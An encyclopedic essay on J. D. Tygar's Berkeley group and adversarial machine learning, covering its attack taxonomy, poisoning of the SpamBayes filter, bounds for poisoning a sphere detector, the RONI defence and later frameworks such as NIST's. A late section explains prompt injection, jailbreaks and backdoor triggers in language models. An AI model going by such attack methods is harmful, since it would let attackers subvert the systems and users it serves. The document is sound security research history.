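# J. D. Tygar and the security of machine learning

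## Who Tygar was and why his group studied attacks on learning systems

J. D. (Doug) Tygar (1962–2020) was a professor of computer security at the University of California, Berkeley. He helped found adversarial machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data when an opponent can choose or alter some of that data. From 2004, his group classified the attacks such an opponent could make, carried out several of them against a spam filter and a network monitoring method, and proved results about how many tries an attacker needs to get past a trained system. Anthony Joseph, another Berkeley professor, was a co-author throughout, and the first authors were often students, including Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein.

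Tygar earned his bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Berkeley in 1982 and his doctorate at Harvard in 1986. He joined Carnegie Mellon University that same year and returned to Berkeley in 1998, with a joint appointment in computer science and the School of Information. He died unexpectedly on 16 January 2020. Much of his career had nothing to do with machine learning. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Justin Douglas Tygar*, he designed cryptographic postage standards for the United States Postal Service, worked on electronic commerce systems such as NetBill, and helped start Berkeley's undergraduate course in computer security.

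In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) examined PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. Alma Whitten was Tygar's student at the time. The paper first appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 1999; the Academic Senate dates it to 2005, probably the year it was reprinted as a book chapter. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP because its interface was good by the standards of consumer software, and they wanted to know whether that was good enough for security. They considered security software usable if its intended users reliably learn which security tasks they have to perform, can work out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it.

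They then gave twelve experienced email users 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to the five members of an imaginary campaign team. Four succeeded. Three sent the secret without encryption, and one of them appeared to think that the program had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted the message, at least at first, with only their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read it. The sample was small, but PGP's protection failed for most of the participants even though no one broke its cryptography.

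The other paper, *Efficient authentication and signing of multicast streams over lossy channels* (Perrig, Canetti and colleagues, 2000), dealt with broadcasting, where one sender streams data, such as internet radio, to perhaps millions of receivers, who each need to check that every packet came from the sender. The usual check that requires little computation uses a secret key shared by sender and receiver. This is unsafe with a large audience, because any receiver who holds the key can forge packets for all the others. Perrig, Canetti and colleagues therefore wanted a scheme that works when only the sender can be trusted, and that also handles lost packets, fast streams and a huge audience. In TESLA, one of the two schemes they proposed, the sender tags each packet using a key that no one else yet has, and releases that key a little later, when it is too late to forge anything with it.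 This delays checking slightly and requires roughly synchronised clocks. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), including Tygar, later described the method for internet engineers in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*.

PGP depended on users who understood keys, and shared-key authentication depended on honest receivers. A program that learns from data also depends on an assumption about its environment, and an attacker can often break that assumption.

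### What a learned filter assumes

A spam filter that learns is trained on messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. The training program finds which features, mostly words, appear more often in spam than in legitimate messages, and produces a classifier, a rule that labels each new message. Intrusion detectors apply the same idea to network traffic. Experts used to write the rules for these detectors by hand, but these rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to learning. When the traffic is unlabelled, a program can instead model what is usual on the network and flag whatever departs far from it.

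Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out the labelled case in its standard form. The training set S consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ describes a message or a network event and yᵢ is its label. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty when the classifier's output f(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ, and zero when the two agree. Training picks, from a family F of candidate rules, the rule with the lowest total penalty:

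f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all pairs in S

The family F must not be too rich. A lookup table that stores the label of every training example has a penalty of zero but is useless on new examples, so designers typically use simple families such as linear rules.

The formula covers only past messages, but the filter has to sort future ones. It therefore relies on the stationarity assumption, which says that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. If that holds, and F is simple enough for the amount of data, a rule that did well on last month's mail will do about as well on next month's.

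The classifier will still make mistakes. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through, and a false positive is a benign input that it blocks. Designers can usually trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which a filter counts a message as spam. A stray advertisement in the inbox is a nuisance, but if false positives keep hiding wanted mail, the owner will soon switch the filter off, which may be what an attacker wants.

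Even without an opponent, stationarity holds only roughly. People write about new things and networks acquire new services, so operators retrain their classifiers from time to time or use an online learner, which updates as data arrive. This works well enough for slow, unintentional drift. But a spammer whose messages are blocked will write "V1@gra" for "Viagra" or pad the advertisement with ordinary words, so that his mail differs from the training data in whatever way most reduces the filter's accuracy.

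The natural response is to retrain the filter on the new spam, but this puts the spammer's messages in the training data. A spammer who knows this can write messages to corrupt what the filter learns. The Berkeley group called this a causative attack, though most people now call it poisoning. An exploratory attack, by contrast, leaves training alone and targets the finished classifier. Online learners are especially exposed because they keep updating. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that this gives the adversary a chance to shape the updates, and that a defender may find it hard to notice if the adversary works slowly.

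### From a research group to a field

Tygar co-founded the Secure Machine Learning group at Berkeley in 2004. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had already analysed learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1993, as a problem in learning theory, and by 2004 other researchers were testing attacks on statistical spam filters. The Berkeley group added the standard method of computer security, in which an analyst judges a defence only after stating who the opponent is and what the opponent wants, knows and can do.

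"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006) asks whether an adversary could manipulate a learning system into permitting a specific intrusion, whether an adversary could degrade the system until administrators had to disable it, and what defences were available. Tygar's group used "attack" for attacks on the learner and "intrusion" for attacks on the computers that the learner protects. They assumed that the adversary knows the learning algorithm, since security engineers distrust any design that is safe only while it stays secret. They also doubted that hiding the training data would help much, because an adversary who knows something about the problem already knows part of the data. The paper contained the first version of the group's classification of attacks and a set of possible defences, which they called speculative.

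Two years later Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) listed open problems. They wanted bounds on how far an adversary can influence a learner, and a measure of how much each kind of information or access helps an attacker. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) set out the classification more fully in *The security of machine learning*, combined it with a survey of known attacks, and used it to plan new ones against SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. The journal received the manuscript in April 2008 and published it in a special issue that grew out of a December 2007 workshop run by Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov, a researcher based in Germany.

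From 2008 the subject had its own regular workshop, AISec, on artificial intelligence and security. Tygar gave an invited talk there in 2010. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, including Tygar, 2011) expanded the talk into a paper and defined the field as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". Tygar also wrote a three-page introduction to attacks, defences and theoretical limits under the same title (Tygar, 2011), one of the few pieces on the subject that he wrote alone.

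### The Dagstuhl workshop of 2012

In September 2012 Tygar, Joseph, Laskov and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari ran a week-long workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany, with Nelson as coordinator. Schloss Dagstuhl's participant list for *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) has 29 names, from both computer security and machine learning. The 22 invited talks covered topics including game-theoretic learning, the cleaning of training data, digital forensics, authorship identification and attackers' use of learning, according to the report by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2013).

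The participants also split into three working groups, on the present use of learning in computer security, on secure learning, and on future applications. They repeatedly raised the worry that security practitioners were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to rely on it. Participants thought that more transparent methods would help, as would letting human operators guide the learning and check its results. They also noted that the field had not properly defined what a secure learner should achieve and lacked benchmarks for measuring it.

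The organisers and Nelson published their conclusions separately as a manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013). They named familiar tasks such as detecting attacks and analysing malicious software, but among questions of method they put the most weight on new formal approaches with provable security guarantees. A proof covers all attacks within stated limits, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a defence that has survived every attack tried so far may fail against the next one. They conceded that research on learning methods with such guarantees had so far been limited.

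Their manifesto also listed areas outside traditional computer security where the same problems might arise, including plagiarism detection, sentiment analysis and computer vision, the last mainly for biometrics. Computer vision became far more important than the list suggested, because within a few years most of the new work on fooling classifiers was about images. The Dagstuhl meetings have since followed the technology, and the 2025 meeting, which Laskov again helped organise, was about large language models (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, *Security and Privacy of LLM*).

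### The book of 2019

Tygar, Joseph, Nelson and Rubinstein gathered the programme's research in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2019. They arranged the book by their own classification of attacks. The first part sets out the notation and framework. The second covers causative attacks, with a chapter each on a simple anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal data, SpamBayes, and a detector of unusual network traffic.

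The part on exploratory attacks has one chapter on how to release a classifier without revealing the private records used to train it, and another on how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that the classifier lets through. The two are grouped together because in both cases the attacker can work from a finished classifier without touching the training data. The grouping is imperfect, since the book's own framework chapter also allows for privacy attacks that tamper with training. The fourth part is a single chapter on open problems, followed by appendixes.

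Much of this had already appeared in papers, but the book runs to more than 300 pages, compared with 28 for the 2010 article. The authors used the extra space for a common notation, full proofs of the results on the sphere detector and on evasion, and a long treatment of privacy that opens with real breaches, such as the search logs that AOL released in 2006. They also discuss repeated games, in which attacker and defender keep adjusting to each other over many rounds.

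The book by Joseph and colleagues came out at an awkward time. They were still writing in 2016, and its Library of Congress catalogue number dates from 2017, two years before publication. Over the same period, research attention moved to deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image and speech recognition, and to adversarial examples, inputs that a model gets wrong because of changes so slight that a person may not notice them. In a 2018 survey, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on such inputs in two years. The book's index entry for deep neural networks lists only two pages of the main text and a line in the glossary. Lippmann, endorsing the book in its front matter, promises "recently discovered surprising weaknesses in deep learning systems", which is accurate but overstates the coverage. Vorobeychik's competing textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning*,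 covered the subject more fully, with a whole chapter on attacking and defending deep learning.

The endorsements are weak evidence of how readers received the book, since both came from colleagues, Lippmann and Roli, who had been at Dagstuhl. The survey by Biggio and Roli is more informative, although it too was written partly by a colleague. They called the group's 2006 paper famous and objected to the common belief that the field began with the deep-learning results of 2014. Vorobeychik's table of contents also suggests the group's influence, since it separates attacks "at decision time" from data poisoning, much as the Berkeley group had separated exploratory from causative attacks in 2006.

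## How the group classified attacks, and what later frameworks changed

The Berkeley group classified attacks on learning systems along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which tamper with training, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Security violation separates attacks on integrity, which get harmful inputs through, from attacks on availability, which make the system unusable. Specificity separates targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a few, such as a particular email, from indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed with any input in a broad class. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues treated the axes as independent, which gives eight classes of attack. They added that each axis, especially specificity, is a spectrum.

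### One spam filter, four attacks

To illustrate the classes, they imagined four attacks on a spam filter that judges messages by their words.

In the causative integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter to accept a future campaign, such as one with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same words, so a filter that records only which words are present, not how often, cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has trained on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the real pitch is more likely to pass. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts, and it works less well for a word like "Viagra", which the filter already treats as a strong sign of spam. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one fixed message to deliver,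 and indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and needs only one to get through.

The causative availability attack instead makes the filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary mail, and when the filter trains on these messages as spam, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam. A dishonest trader might use the targeted version to stop a competitor from receiving a customer's order, while the indiscriminate version blocks so much legitimate mail that the owner gives up on the filter. The group had already carried out both versions against SpamBayes, in work published in 2008.

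Most real spammers use exploratory integrity attacks. They disguise a message without changing the filter, for example by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. They need a way to check whether the disguise worked, and each change may make the advertisement less persuasive.

In the example of an exploratory availability attack, the spammer sends a huge campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. Bounce messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's wanted mail. This example fits the class poorly because the attack exploits nothing the filter has learned and would work just as well on an inbox with no filter.

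The group never quite settled on one definition of availability. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes useless. By that definition, an attack that let nearly all spam through would violate both integrity and availability. The 2010 definition, denial of service "usually via false positives", separates integrity from availability better. In their 2011 paper, Huang, Joseph and colleagues returned to errors of both kinds in the list of definitions, but mentioned only false positives in the explanation below it.

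### Attacks as a game

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues also tied the classes to a formal game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E, which shapes the data that the classifier will face in use. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T, which shapes the training data.
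3. A training set X arrives, either from the distribution that A_T produces or, in an exploratory attack, from one that the attacker cannot change. The defender's procedure learns the classifier f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure A_E uses whatever the attacker knows about X and f to produce a distribution of new inputs, and a set E of evaluation data comes from it.
5. The total cost to the defender is Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in E. The function C gives a cost for each combination of an input x, the classifier's label f(x) and the true label y.

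For simplicity, they assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

Influence determines which moves the attacker can make, since only a causative attacker can choose A_T. Security violation and specificity determine the costs. In the examples here, 1 means spam and 0 means legitimate mail. If the attacker wants one particular spam message x₀ delivered, C(x₀, 0, 1) is high and all other costs are low. If the attacker wants to block legitimate mail in general, C(x, 1, 0) is high for every legitimate message x.

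The defender must choose H before seeing any tampered data, and the attacker can respond to that choice. The attacker may also submit test inputs to the finished classifier and watch how it labels them. An earlier model by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues instead put the defender a step ahead, which is a risky assumption if spammers can test their messages. Barreno and colleagues used their game mainly to describe attacks precisely, and did not solve it for the best strategies.

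They also considered a repeated version in which the attacker may control all the data. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. The defender's regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best expert in hindsight. For some versions of this game, known strategies bring the average regret per round close to zero over time. An attacker then has to defeat every expert, which is harder than defeating one. But low regret helps the defender little if a single attack works on all of them.

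### Privacy, knowledge and capability

The 2011 paper merged the two games into one and added privacy as a third security violation. An attacker violates privacy by using the system's responses to infer confidential information in its training data, such as the contents of a user's mail. The group had written in 2006 that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal something about its training data, but they had not made this a separate class of attack.

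Huang, Joseph and colleagues discussed privacy mainly through differential privacy, a definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Take two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single record, and a procedure M that publishes something learned from a database after adding random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output t,

log( Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ) ≤ ε

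If ε is 0.1, any output is at most about 11% more likely with one database than with the other, so it gives very little evidence about the record that differs.

This protects even against an attacker who knows every record except one and has unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could simulate M for each possible value of the missing record, query the real M many times, and choose the value whose simulated outputs match best. If ε is small enough, and the number of queries grows more slowly than the database, the noise hides the difference and the attack will probably fail. The same holds if the attacker wrote all the other records, so the guarantee covers causative attacks on privacy as well as exploratory ones. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The group suspected that randomness might also help against attacks on integrity and availability, but knew of few positive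 results.

They also described what an attacker knows in more detail. As in 2006, they assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they now cited Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle, published in an 1883 work on military cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on secrets its owner cannot realistically keep. The features that a classifier uses could stay secret in principle, but an attacker can often guess them, since most text filters look at words. It is more reasonable to assume that the attacker has not seen all the training data, although a spammer knows at least the part he sent. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, but they warned that a defender who plans only for that attacker may be too pessimistic.

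The group described two models of an attacker's capability. In the insertion model, the attacker can add only a small number of data points but has full control over their content. This suits spam, because a spammer can write any message but can get only so many into the training set. The natural measure of the attack is the number of messages it needs. In the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the data points, but only by a limited amount. This suits a detector that measures network traffic hour by hour. Each data point includes many other people's traffic, so the attacker can add to it but can't fully control it. This attack is measured by the total size of the change.

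The labels users give messages also limit the attacker. The group thought an attacker might trick a user into marking a strange but legitimate message as spam, but that users would rarely mark spam as legitimate. For SpamBayes, they therefore considered integrity attacks that need spam to be marked as legitimate unrealistic, and concentrated on availability attacks. The reordered sales pitch avoids this problem because the message sent for training really is harmless.

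### The defences proposed in 2006

The first version of the classification included a table of speculative defences against almost every class of attack. Barreno and colleagues left testing these defences to later research.

Against causative attacks they proposed regularisation, a standard statistical method that penalises complicated rules. Training then minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

where J(f) is larger for more complicated rules and λ sets how much this matters. A simpler rule leaves the attacker fewer irregularities to exploit, and the penalty can also build in what experts already know, so that the training data have less influence. But legitimate data then have less influence as well, and the filter adapts more slowly to real changes.

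The group proposed randomisation as a defence against targeted causative attacks and targeted exploratory attacks on integrity. A targeted attacker has to move one particular input across the classifier's boundary, which takes more work if the boundary's position is partly random. Randomisation also increases the classifier's ordinary error rate. By 2010 the group expected randomised classifiers to be useful in only a few situations, since an attacker could still get the same information with more effort.

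For exploratory attacks, the defenses in the table relied mostly on hiding information, which was a weak basis given the authors' own doubts about secrecy. Outside the table, they suggested testing the classifier on known intrusions after each round of training, and watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the boundary, which could mean that someone was probing it. They also suggested that a defender could deceive an attacker into believing that a certain intrusion would get through, and then watch for anyone who tried it.

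The table had no defence for indiscriminate exploratory attacks on availability. The group's table of attacks was blank at the same place.

### Where the scheme fits badly

The scheme assumes a filter with two labels, and even SpamBayes has a third, "unsure". False positives and false negatives have clear meanings only if one label stands for "harmful". If a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, for example, the error may be deadly, but it is neither a false positive nor a false negative. The group knew about this limitation and left systems with more labels to future work.

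Exploratory attacks on availability were a second weak point. In their 2010 survey of published attacks, the only examples Barreno and colleagues found for this class were ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic whether or not it uses machine learning. They suspected that an attacker who could not alter the training data would have easier ways to deny service than attacking the learner. But they did describe one possible attack, on spam filters that checked attached pictures for advertisements. Checking pictures took much longer than reading text, so an attacker could send many emails with pictures to make the filter fall behind and delay or even block the mail.

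Researchers later built attacks of this kind on neural networks, using inputs called sponge examples that make a network consume as much time or energy as possible. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call them energy-latency attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and class them as attacks on availability that require only the ability to query the model. The class is therefore no longer empty, but the new attacks fit only the 2010 definition, which allowed for denial of service without classification errors. They also fall outside the group's game because its costs depend only on labels. An input that the classifier labels correctly after a minute of computing adds nothing to the defender's cost.

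### From the three axes to *Wild Patterns*

In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli said they based their framework on the Berkeley taxonomy and its later extensions. They described an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal includes the Berkeley axes of security violation and specificity, and adds error specificity for systems with many labels. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and error-generic if any wrong label will do.

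Biggio and Roli represented an attacker's knowledge as a list of four items: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a substitute classifier on similar data. A black-box attacker supposedly knows nothing and can only send queries. Biggio and Roli objected that even this attacker knows something, since anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on animal pictures.

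Capability covers influence, for which they noted that most people now say poisoning and evasion, and any limits on how the attacker can change the data. A malware author, for example, has to keep the program working. Strategy then turns the description into a calculation. Given initial attack samples D, the attacker looks for the best altered version D*:

D* ∈ argmax over D′ in Φ(D) of A(D′, θ)

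Here Φ(D) is the set of changes that the attacker can make, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well the attack achieves its goal. The Berkeley game did not specify the attacker's procedure, whereas this formula defines a problem that researchers can often solve by computer. They can also repeat the calculation with increasingly large Φ and plot how the classifier's accuracy falls. A classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate under a strong attack.

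The newer scheme was narrower in other ways. Biggio and Roli's summary table of attacks still lists nothing under availability for attackers who can change only test data. It also lists nothing under privacy for attackers who can change training data, although the 2011 paper had allowed for such attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, later researchers have shown that poisoning can help an attacker infer properties of the training data, such as the share of people in it with some sensitive trait.

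### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST report of March 2025 classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In June 2025 NIST noted on the report's web page that there was an error on the page of the report that lists most of the attack classes. The table below matches the Berkeley classes with the terms that Biggio and Roli used in 2018 and with NIST's terms for predictive systems, which assign labels or estimate numbers.

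| Berkeley class | 2018 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, including backdoors | Targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning |
| Causative, availability | Poisoning that maximises errors | Availability poisoning |
| Causative, privacy | None | No separate class |
| Exploratory, integrity | Evasion | Evasion |
| Exploratory, availability | None | Energy-latency attack |
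| Exploratory, privacy | Model extraction, model inversion | Data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference, model extraction |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker teaches a model during training, such as a sticker that makes the model misread any stop sign it is on. The attacker must tamper with the training data and later present the trigger. The Berkeley game already allowed for this combination, because a causative attacker chooses both A_T and A_E.

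The match is less exact than it looks in the table. Vassilev and colleagues treat availability poisoning as indiscriminate and put poisoning aimed at a few inputs under integrity. NIST would therefore classify the group's targeted attack on availability, which makes a filter block one legitimate email, as an integrity attack. "Targeted" has also acquired a second meaning. In evasion, NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model assigns. Biggio and Roli had avoided this usage because it could be confused with the older sense.

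The Berkeley group defined causative attacks by control over training data. NIST's list of attacker capabilities also includes the ability to corrupt a model's parameters or the training program's source code. These capabilities matter when many parties train a model together, or when a company downloads a model that someone else trained.

NIST's classes of privacy attack show the limits of differential privacy, which the 2011 paper relied on. Differential privacy protects against data reconstruction and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training set). It does not stop an attacker from copying the model, and it has done poorly against property inference. Its users often choose large values of ε to keep their results accurate. The 2020 US census used 19.61, which under the definition above would allow an output to be over 300 million times more likely with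 one database than with the other.

Vassilev and colleagues credit other researchers by name for parts of their classification, but not the Berkeley group. They do credit the group's experiments, and list the attack on SpamBayes among the first poisoning attacks. However, they wrongly expand RONI, the group's "Reject On Negative Impact" defence, as "Region of Non-Interest". They also wrongly describe the SpamBayes attack as requiring full knowledge of the filter and its training data, whereas Joseph and colleagues reported that knowing the victim's language was enough.

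Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, required bigger additions, and NIST gives it a separate taxonomy. One new class of attack is prompt injection, which is possible because a large language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text, so an attacker's text can act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the system will read, and the victim is often the user. Prompt injection is an exploratory attack by the Berkeley definition because it does not interfere with training. It also gives attackers new ways to violate availability, because a planted instruction can make the model carry out a long task before it answers or stop it from using its search tool.

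NIST also added misuse as a fourth goal, alongside availability, integrity and privacy. In misuse, the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A jailbreak resembles a false negative in a spam filter, since the request gets past the model's refusals, but these restrictions are often meant to protect other people from the user, whereas a spam filter protects its user. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also train it further until it stops refusing, instead of evading the refusals.

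## Corrupting the training data: attacks and defences

A poisoning attack works only if the attacker can get enough bad data into the training set. The Berkeley group studied how much is enough, using proofs for simple learners and experiments for a spam filter and a network monitor. They also tested ways to make poisoning harder.

### How much bad data is enough

Kearns and Li had answered the question for the worst case in 1993. In their model, a learner must, with high probability, reach an error rate below some target ε. The attacker controls a share β of the training examples and can give them any content and any label. As Barreno and colleagues summarised the result in 2010, the attacker can in general prevent the learner from succeeding if

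β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 10% errors, this is about 9% of the data.

An example with a filter trained on 1,000 messages shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that a tenth of all mail is newsletters, and that the filter can learn whether newsletters are spam only from the training labels. The attacker supplies 91 newsletters with the wrong label. About 91 of the 909 honest messages are newsletters with the right label. The training data now has about as many newsletters labelled spam as not spam, so the filter can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies a tenth of all mail.

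No learner can do better than this limit in the worst case. But an attacker who controls a smaller share of the training data may still succeed, because many learning algorithms fail well below the limit.

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort an attacker would need to fool a very simple detector that learns only what normal data look like. The detector averages its training points to find a centre, draws a sphere of fixed radius R around it, and treats any point outside the sphere as an anomaly. It keeps retraining, but only on new points that already fall inside the sphere. The attacker wants it to classify as normal one particular intrusion that currently lies outside. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data.

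The attacker's best move is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target. Each point pulls the centre towards the target, and after retraining the edge has moved as well, so the next point can go a little further out. But every point also adds weight to the average, which makes the centre harder to move. If the detector started with N points, the first attack point moves the centre by R/(N + 1), the next by R/(N + 2), and so on. After M attack points the total shift, measured in radii, is

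1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) ≤ ln((N + M)/N)

To shift the sphere by D radii, the attacker therefore needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 earlier points, an attacker needs about 1,718 attack points for a shift of one radius and about 19,086 for a shift of three. An attacker with fewer rounds of retraining needs even more, because a point cannot build on the shift caused by others in the same round. In a simpler version with no earlier data, a shift of three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds but only 10 over ten rounds.

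This exponential growth in the number of attack points protects the defender only if the detector keeps all its data. Real detectors usually discard old data to follow changes in normal behaviour. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed such detectors in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. If a detector holds 1,000 points and each new point replaces a random old one, the centre is always the mean of 1,000 points. Each attack point therefore moves it by R/1,000 on average, however long the attack has been running, and a shift of three radii takes about 3,000 points instead of 19,086.

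Kloft and Laskov also found that outside constraints can make the attack arbitrarily hard. If the attacker controls only part of the traffic, legitimate points keep pulling the centre back. As the sphere drifts, it also rejects more normal traffic, so a defender who limits the false positive rate limits the drift. Under such constraints, the attacker cannot move the sphere beyond a certain distance. Their experiments on real web traffic agreed closely with the calculated bounds.

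### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a working spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They restricted the attack in two ways. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and the victim always trained on the attack emails as spam.

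SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how many spam and legitimate emails contain it. If a is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and b the share of the legitimate mail that does, the raw score is

P(w) = a / (a + b)

The filter then mixes this with a prior guess x, so that a word it has seen only once or twice does not get an extreme score:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

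Here N(w) is the total number of training emails that contain the word, and s is the strength of the prior. A score near 1 means the word suggests spam.

In an inbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, with x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that appears in 10 legitimate emails and no spam has a score of about 0.05. If the victim trains on 101 attack emails that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.90. The score of a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam emails, rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through rare words, such as names and technical terms, which are often the filter's best evidence that a message is legitimate.

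SpamBayes scores a whole message by selecting up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and using a standard statistical test to combine those scores into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it passes a message that scores 0.15 or less, marks it as spam above 0.9, and labels it "unsure" in between. If a message had only five words that SpamBayes could use, all like the rare word above, the attack would raise its score from almost 0 to more than 0.99.

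Raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so the attacker does best to include as many words as possible. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary to make the filter block legitimate mail in general. Nelson and colleagues tried the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated an "optimal" attack that included every word the victim's mail might contain.

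The focused attack targets one expected email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from arriving sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The attack emails can be much shorter, but the attacker has to guess which words the target email will contain.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attacks on a public collection of about 92,000 emails, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on. In the focused attack, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in a target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. However, this test covered only 20 targets and used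 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000.

The 1% figure understates the scale of the dictionary attack because it counts messages rather than words. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. A filter that limited how much it learned from any one email would have been much harder to poison this way.

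Filter developers noticed this too. Justin Mason, who had created another popular filter, SpamAssassin, suggested limiting the number of words that the filter trains on per message in *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list. He thought the attack was very similar to one in a 2004 report from Dalhousie University, and said he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes that earlier work, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

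Mason's observation is a fair reason to doubt the threat, though not the experiment. Most spammers want their own messages delivered, and breaking a stranger's filter is a roundabout way to do it. But spammers may poison filters without meaning to. In his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reproduced real emails that looked like dictionary or focused attacks. Several were full of rare words, and a filter trained on them would probably have treated those words as signs of spam. The senders may only have been trying to get past filters.

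### Throwing out harmful messages

The group's main defence for SpamBayes was RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which tests each new message before the filter may learn from it. In the 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues carried out the test as follows:

1. Draw three small training sets of 100 messages from mail the filter already has, each with a separate quiz set of 100 messages whose labels are known.
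2. Train one classifier on each small training set alone, and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Compare how well the two classifiers do on the quiz, separately for spam and for legitimate mail, and average the differences over the three sets.
4. Do the same for 50 ordinary messages, to find out how much accuracy normally changes when one message is added.
5. Reject the new message if it lowers accuracy by more than three standard deviations below the median for the ordinary messages.

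RONI caught every dictionary email but did badly against focused attacks. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter still labelled correctly when attack emails made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. For the focused attacks, it shows the share of targeted emails that the filter still labelled as legitimate.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, optimal | 4.6% | 95% |
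| Dictionary, Usenet | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Aspell | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

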